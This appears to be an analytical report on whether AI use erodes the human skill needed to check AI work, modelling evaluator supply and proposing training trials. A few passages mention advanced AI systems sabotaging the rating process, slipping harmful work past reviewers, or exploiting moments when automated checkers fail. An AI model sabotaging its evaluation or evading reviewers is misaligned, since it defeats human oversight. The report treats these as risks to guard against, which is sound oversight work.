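Software can replace human checking for some kinds of work. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. In 2026, AI systems wrote Lean-checked proofs of major results, and nobody has to read every line of these proofs to know they are valid.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, and asks an AI to prove that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so Lean would correctly accept the proof even though the program is useless. The statement also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

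Lean's definitions can cause less obvious mismatches. In its natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem about a bank balance could therefore be true in Lean without covering overdrafts. An AI can help by listing odd cases, such as the empty list, but a person has to decide which behaviour is acceptable.

Proof checkers reduce the need for people who can follow a long proof and increase the need for people who can read and write precise statements. The experiments in school mathematics and programming did not test how well people read and write such statements. Many other tasks, such as advising a client or diagnosing a patient, have no complete formal statement to check.

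### Everyday output and frontier systems

Everyday evaluation means checking a piece of work, such as a contract or a function, that a better-informed person could usually judge right or wrong. Evaluating a frontier system, one of the most capable models, can mean judging whether it is safe to release or whether thousands of pages of its research are sound, and there may be no known answer to check against. Jain and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might learn to sabotage the rating process, which the statistics chatbot and the rigged calculator did not do.

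The best models may already be too capable for trained people to check their work directly. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed difficult written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4, but they did not consistently adopt its better answers. If a model is far better than every reviewer, making the reviewers slightly more skilled will do little to help them check its work directly.

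Expertise would still be useful for indirect checks. Someone has to choose which parts of a result to test, plant errors to find out whether an AI checker works, and decide whether an experiment supports a claim about safety. This work needs people who understand the subject and how AI systems fail. No trial with pupils or junior staff has measured whether AI use makes people worse at these tasks.

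*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Lost expertise would widen that gap, but so would a shortage of staff or a company's decision to save time, so better training would fix only part of the problem.

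The trials on pupils and junior staff are fairly relevant to everyday evaluation, since many of the same people will soon be checking AI-written work. They are much weaker evidence about today's frontier evaluators, who are few, highly trained and experienced. The Trio experiment tested work more like theirs, but it covered one unfamiliar library and lasted about an hour. The senior patent lawyers, whose level of experience is more like that of frontier evaluators, showed no sign of losing skill over three months, but they worked in a very different field.

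A more direct trial would give AI assistants to a random half of a group of AI researchers for several months. The whole group would then review research code with planted flaws, some deliberately hidden, with and without AI. Until someone runs such a trial, the experiments on pupils and junior staff are relevant to evaluating frontier AI mainly because some of those people may later have to do that work.

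## Training enough people who can evaluate AI

The number of people in a profession or an AI laboratory who can check AI's work depends on how AI affects learning, but also on how many people enter the field, how many of them become good at it and how long they stay. Even a perfect experiment on AI and learning would therefore not show whether there will be enough people to do the checking.

### Why a shortage appears late

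Suppose a country has 1,000 people who can evaluate a certain kind of AI output. Each works for 25 years after qualifying, and their ages are evenly spread, so 40 retire every year and 40 new people have to qualify to replace them. If only 20 do, the total falls by 20 a year. After five years there are still 900 evaluators, and few employers would notice. But the total keeps falling until it reaches 500 after 25 years, the most that 20 new people a year with 25-year careers can sustain.

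In the long run:

number of evaluators = people hired each year × share who reach the standard × years they then work

| | Hired each year | Share who reach the standard | Years of work | Eventual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 50% | 25 | 1,000 |
| Half as many hired | 40 | 50% | 25 | 500 |
| Fewer reach the standard | 80 | 40% | 25 | 800 |
| Shorter careers | 80 | 50% | 20 | 800 |
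| All three | 40 | 40% | 20 | 320 |

AI could affect all three factors. Firms may hire fewer juniors if AI does their work. If juniors don't learn the skill, a smaller share will reach the standard. Deskilling would shorten the time qualified people remain good enough.

The learning experiments mostly concern the share of people who reach the standard. A loss of 0.19 SD, as with the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish classes, would cut that share from 50% to about 42% and eventually leave about 850 evaluators. With a higher standard that only 10% used to reach, the same loss would cut the share to about 7%, a fall of nearly a third. A gain of 0.19 SD, the average in Contractor and Reyes's pool of trials, would raise the share from 50% to about 58% and the eventual number of evaluators to about 1,150. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve and that evaluation skill changes as much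 as test scores do, which nobody has shown. Halving the number of people hired would have a larger effect than either change.

A shortage takes longer to show when training is long. If juniors need five years to qualify, halving the intake today doesn't reduce the number of evaluators until year 5. Suppose firms notice the problem in year 10, when 900 evaluators remain, and go back to hiring 80 juniors a year that same year. The total still falls to 800 by year 15, stays there until year 30 and returns to 1,000 only in year 40. Firms could recover sooner by hiring more than 80 a year, but they would have fewer experienced people to train the new hires.

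A shortage of evaluators may not show up as unfilled posts. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) points out that having fewer evaluators makes each check more expensive, so organizations may check less.

### Are fewer people starting out?

The best evidence on entry-level jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared jobs in which AI could do or speed up many tasks to jobs less exposed to AI. In June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the highly exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

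From November 2022 to June 2026, these young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the highly exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the others. The 19% is the relative gap between those two changes (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Most of the gap seems to come from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissals.

AI may not be the main cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists interest rates, tax changes and a correction after overhiring in 2021 as other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Torsten Slok attributes the problem to a job market with little hiring and little firing. A general slowdown would not easily explain why young people's employment grew in jobs less exposed to AI. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or account for exposure to interest-rate rises.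 But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps. The researchers call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

The payroll data also cover all kinds of jobs exposed to AI, most of which do not train people to evaluate it. If the intake of future evaluators stayed 19% lower, the invented country would end up with about 810 evaluators instead of 1,000. But some young people may start later or learn the work elsewhere.

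Research assistants clean data and run the first estimates for economists, and many later become economists themselves. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used AI models to read the acknowledgments of 11,718 National Bureau of Economic Research working papers. The share of papers thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% afterwards. With only 2018 and 2019 as the baseline, the fall was 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

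In a small series on statistical methods, only 2 of 28 papers (7%) thanked a research assistant in 2026, compared with 29–52% in each earlier year. Wallsten found this drop after inspecting every field, so it may be due to chance, and the same economists thanked assistants in 39% of their other 2026 papers. Outside this series, thanks to assistants did not fall more where economists more often reported using AI. So far, this is weak evidence that AI is replacing assistants. But papers appear long after the work behind them, and AI that can carry out a whole analysis arrived only in 2025, so any effect may not be visible yet.

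### Why firms may train too few people

A university professor argues in the Brookings commentary on "borrowed expertise" that today's productivity gains depend on experts who developed their judgement before AI. As these experts retire, firms will need replacements, but nobody will have trained them. Each firm can save money by hiring fewer juniors and recruiting experienced people from competitors later, but this fails if every firm does it.

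The retirement problem is real, but the argument also assumes that people who learn with AI will have worse judgement, and the experiments do not support such a general claim. In response to the idea of AI as a tutor, the professor says that students use chatbots to get answers and would leave one that refused to give them. Many students do ask for answers, but Contractor and Reyes's students still learned more with an ordinary chatbot.

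Automation may make training juniors harder to afford, even for firms that want to do it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models juniors who learn by working beside experts. The juniors have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skill, so they do useful routine work in exchange for training. Once a machine does that work, they have less to offer the best experts. Some then learn from less skilled experts, and expertise spreads more slowly. This can happen even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, so counting those jobs would not detect the slowdown.

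Better AI checkers could weaken the incentive further. The economist Li Gan and the AI safety researcher Eric Gan simulated an organization that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, assumed that the organization bears the full cost of every missed error and funds as much practice as is worthwhile:

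| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organization stops routine practice because extra human skill would catch very few more errors on a normal day. This may be reasonable, since its total costs are lower, but it is dangerous if errors cluster when the checker fails, as they might if an AI system were trying to sabotage the work. The percentages come from the model's assumptions, not measurements.

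Retraining people after a failure may also be too late. If skill fades by 10% a quarter and new training takes a year to help, a team has to start with 1.37 times the skill it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³) to still be good enough for the fourth quarter's decisions. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) reach a similar conclusion about incentives using a different model, in which a firm spends less on preserving workers' skills as its AI becomes more reliable.

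### Could AI train people faster?

AI may train people better than older methods. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a robot while AI showed them an expert's movements. They stayed ahead of a control group in three assessments without the guidance, unlike the guided learners in the 1968 joystick experiment. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with just 12 trainee radiologists. Those who trained with AI scored 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a larger trial by Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 participants practised empathic communication. AI feedback on their attempts produced a gain of 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

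None of these trials tested whether people could find errors in AI's work, but they make a higher pass rate plausible. In the invented country, raising the pass rate from 50% to 75% would leave 750 evaluators even if firms hired only half as many juniors. Keeping all 1,000 would require every junior to reach the standard. Faster training would help less. If juniors qualified two years sooner and retired at the same age, halving hiring would leave 540 evaluators instead of 500. In a hopeful case of Ide's model, technology also lets each of the best experts supervise more juniors.

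The country may also need fewer evaluators, since AI can already find many errors that people miss. If AI halved the human checking needed for each piece of work, 500 people would be enough, provided the amount of work stayed the same. But the amount of work may grow. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the last two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

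### Time without AI

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skills. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, occasionally including whole departures and arrivals, and to assess their performance. Captains decide when it is safe, based on weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The guidance discourages quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

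Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted manual skill better than total flying experience did. This result fits the policy but does not prove that it works, because better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. Government auditors found in 2016 that the FAA could not easily determine how often pilots flew by hand. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group, describes an industry survey in which many pilots still reported that their manual skills had declined, so encouragement alone may change little.

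Nuclear regulation is stricter. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators also take an annual operating test.

An FAA safety document cites NASA research in which mental skills such as recognizing failures faded quickly without practice. Evaluating AI is probably more like recognizing a failure than like steering an aircraft, so evaluators have reason to practice often.

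Schools can provide unaided practice by having students do some writing and problem-solving in supervised lessons, but this takes up teaching time. Firms that provide such practice lose some output. On the website *No AI Fridays*, the programmer lazilyevaluated half-jokingly urges software teams to turn off their AI assistants one day a week. Staff surveyed by Anthropic (2025) estimated that AI raised their productivity by 50% on average. At that rate, a team using AI all week produces as much in five days as it would in 7.5 days without AI. Turning AI off for one day reduces that to 7 days' worth, a loss of about 7%. If AI tripled output, the loss would be about 13%.

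The website has no data on whether the unaided day preserves anyone's skills. It could easily fail to do so if people save hard tasks for days when they can use AI. Beginners may also learn little by struggling alone. People who practised writing cover letters without help or examples hardly improved, so unaided practice should probably include feedback from someone more experienced.

### Tests of what people understand

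Regular unaided tests show whether the practice is working. An organization can plant known errors in finished work, mix it with sound work and ask people to review both. It has to count false alarms too. Gan and Gan recommend a standard score for this:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who catches 80% of errors and rejects 20% of sound work scores 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. Someone who catches 50% of errors and rejects only 5% of sound work scores 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. The two are about equally good at telling faulty work from sound work, but the first catches far more errors because they reject work more readily.

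Most of the work is in preparing the material. Even with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, a score of 1.64 has a margin of error of about ±0.5. The tests also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and people may learn to recognize those without getting better at finding others.

STOC's committee worries that AI lets people submit papers they do not understand, so every 2027 submission needs a video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the proof. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should run 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author on screen. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. STOC also limits each author to five papers and does not allow anonymous submissions, according to its *Explaining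 the New Policies*.

Watching all 1,665 videos once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but a recording is a weaker test than an interview because an author can rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand much less. The rule could also penalize good researchers who are poor speakers. Explaining one's own paper is also different from finding a mistake in somebody else's, so a good video is only indirect evidence of evaluation skill. The committee describes the rules as experiments and has not yet published any results.

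### Attempting first and practising on simulated cases

Asking people to attempt a task before they consult AI takes only a few minutes, and any school or firm can try it, but the evidence is mixed. Starting without a chatbot helped people remember more from a timed essay. However, students in Berlin learned less when they had to wait for an AI tutor, and judging the evidence first did not help people check health claims a week later. Trattner also describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which checking a misleading assistant's answers made people trust it less. Lower trust could help them catch an error at the time, but the experiment did not test later skill.

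Requiring an attempt before showing the answer fails if people type anything to unlock it. It may also fail beginners who try honestly but cannot tell what they got wrong. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of a revision were about three times as high after specific advice as after questions that only prompted students to reflect. Beginners may need a proper correction after their attempt, which AI could provide.

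Simulated cases can provide practice that ordinary work no longer does. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. An AI laboratory could ask junior staff to review research containing planted errors, such as a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test or test data that had leaked into the training data. Laboratories also run exercises in which an AI tries to get harmful work past reviewers, and these could supply more cases.

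Experts would have to prepare and check the cases, though AI could draft many of them. Training could fail if the planted errors were too obvious or became outdated as models improved. One engineer told Anthropic that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior. Real examples like this would probably make better exercises than simple mistakes.

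### Protecting junior posts

Practice and tests cannot help people who never get a job in the field. Protecting junior posts increases the number of people in training, but it is expensive. If half of juniors reach the standard after five years, producing one evaluator takes ten years of junior work. If each junior costs £40,000 a year (an invented figure), that is £400,000, minus the value of what the juniors produce. Spread over a 25-year career, the £400,000 comes to £16,000 a year. A single firm may not recover that money if the evaluator leaves for a competitor, so an industry body or government may have to share the cost.

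I found no trial-based evidence for this policy.

The posts could also fail to train juniors who spend their time approving AI output. Cline argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that reviewing a legal draft requires the judgement that lawyers develop by writing their own drafts, and that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft. The cover-letter experiments are evidence against the second claim, but a cover letter is much simpler than a legal argument, so a junior post should probably include some drafting from scratch.

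Juniors also need time with experienced colleagues. One of the Anthropic staff interviewed in 2025 said junior people now came with questions less often. A firm could keep its junior posts and still lose much of the teaching, so it would also have to set aside senior staff's time.

### A trial of a training policy

Researchers could test unaided practice and simulated cases together among junior programmers who already use AI at work. They might recruit 60 teams of eight from several firms and randomly assign half the teams in each firm to the training. For a year, those teams would spend half a day a week reviewing code without AI, including code with planted faults, and a senior programmer would then go through what they had missed. The other teams would spend that time on their usual work with AI. Randomizing whole teams would make it harder for the training to spread to programmers in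 the comparison group.

Everyone would take an unaided review test before the trial, at the end of the year and six months later. Each test would contain 40 new code changes, half of them faulty. Programmers would decide which to reject and explain each fault they found, and graders who did not know which group each programmer was in would mark the explanations. The main outcome would be the difference in d′ between groups six months after the training ended. The researchers would also report the share of each group that reached a standard fixed in advance, because that share determines how many evaluators the policy would produce.

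Participants would then review a second set of changes with AI that sometimes gave wrong advice, to show whether the unaided scores predict performance under normal working conditions. With participants' consent, the researchers could also link the scores to records of AI use, as Fan proposes. They would pay people for accurate reviews and try to test those who had left their firms, since weaker juniors might be more likely to leave.

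If 10% of the variation in scores came from differences between teams, the 480 programmers would provide about as much information as 282 people assigned individually. The margin of error would be about ±0.23 SD, or ±0.17 SD if the first test explained half of the variation in later scores. The trial could therefore detect a useful gain but not a very small one. The researchers would also have to measure lost output so that firms could judge whether the gain was worth it.

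Gan and Gan propose a related trial in which teams receive an AI checking tool in random order until all of them have it. The trial would test whether the tool weakens unaided skill, and firms may accept it more readily because every team eventually gets the tool. But once every team has it, there is no comparison group left, which makes effects over several years hard to measure.

Testing protected junior posts would require randomizing firms. If a government offered to pay for 200 posts and firms applied for 400, it could allocate the funding by lottery. Researchers would then count how many juniors each firm employed, because some firms would use the money for people they would have hired anyway. Five years later, the researchers would give the juniors the same unaided review test.
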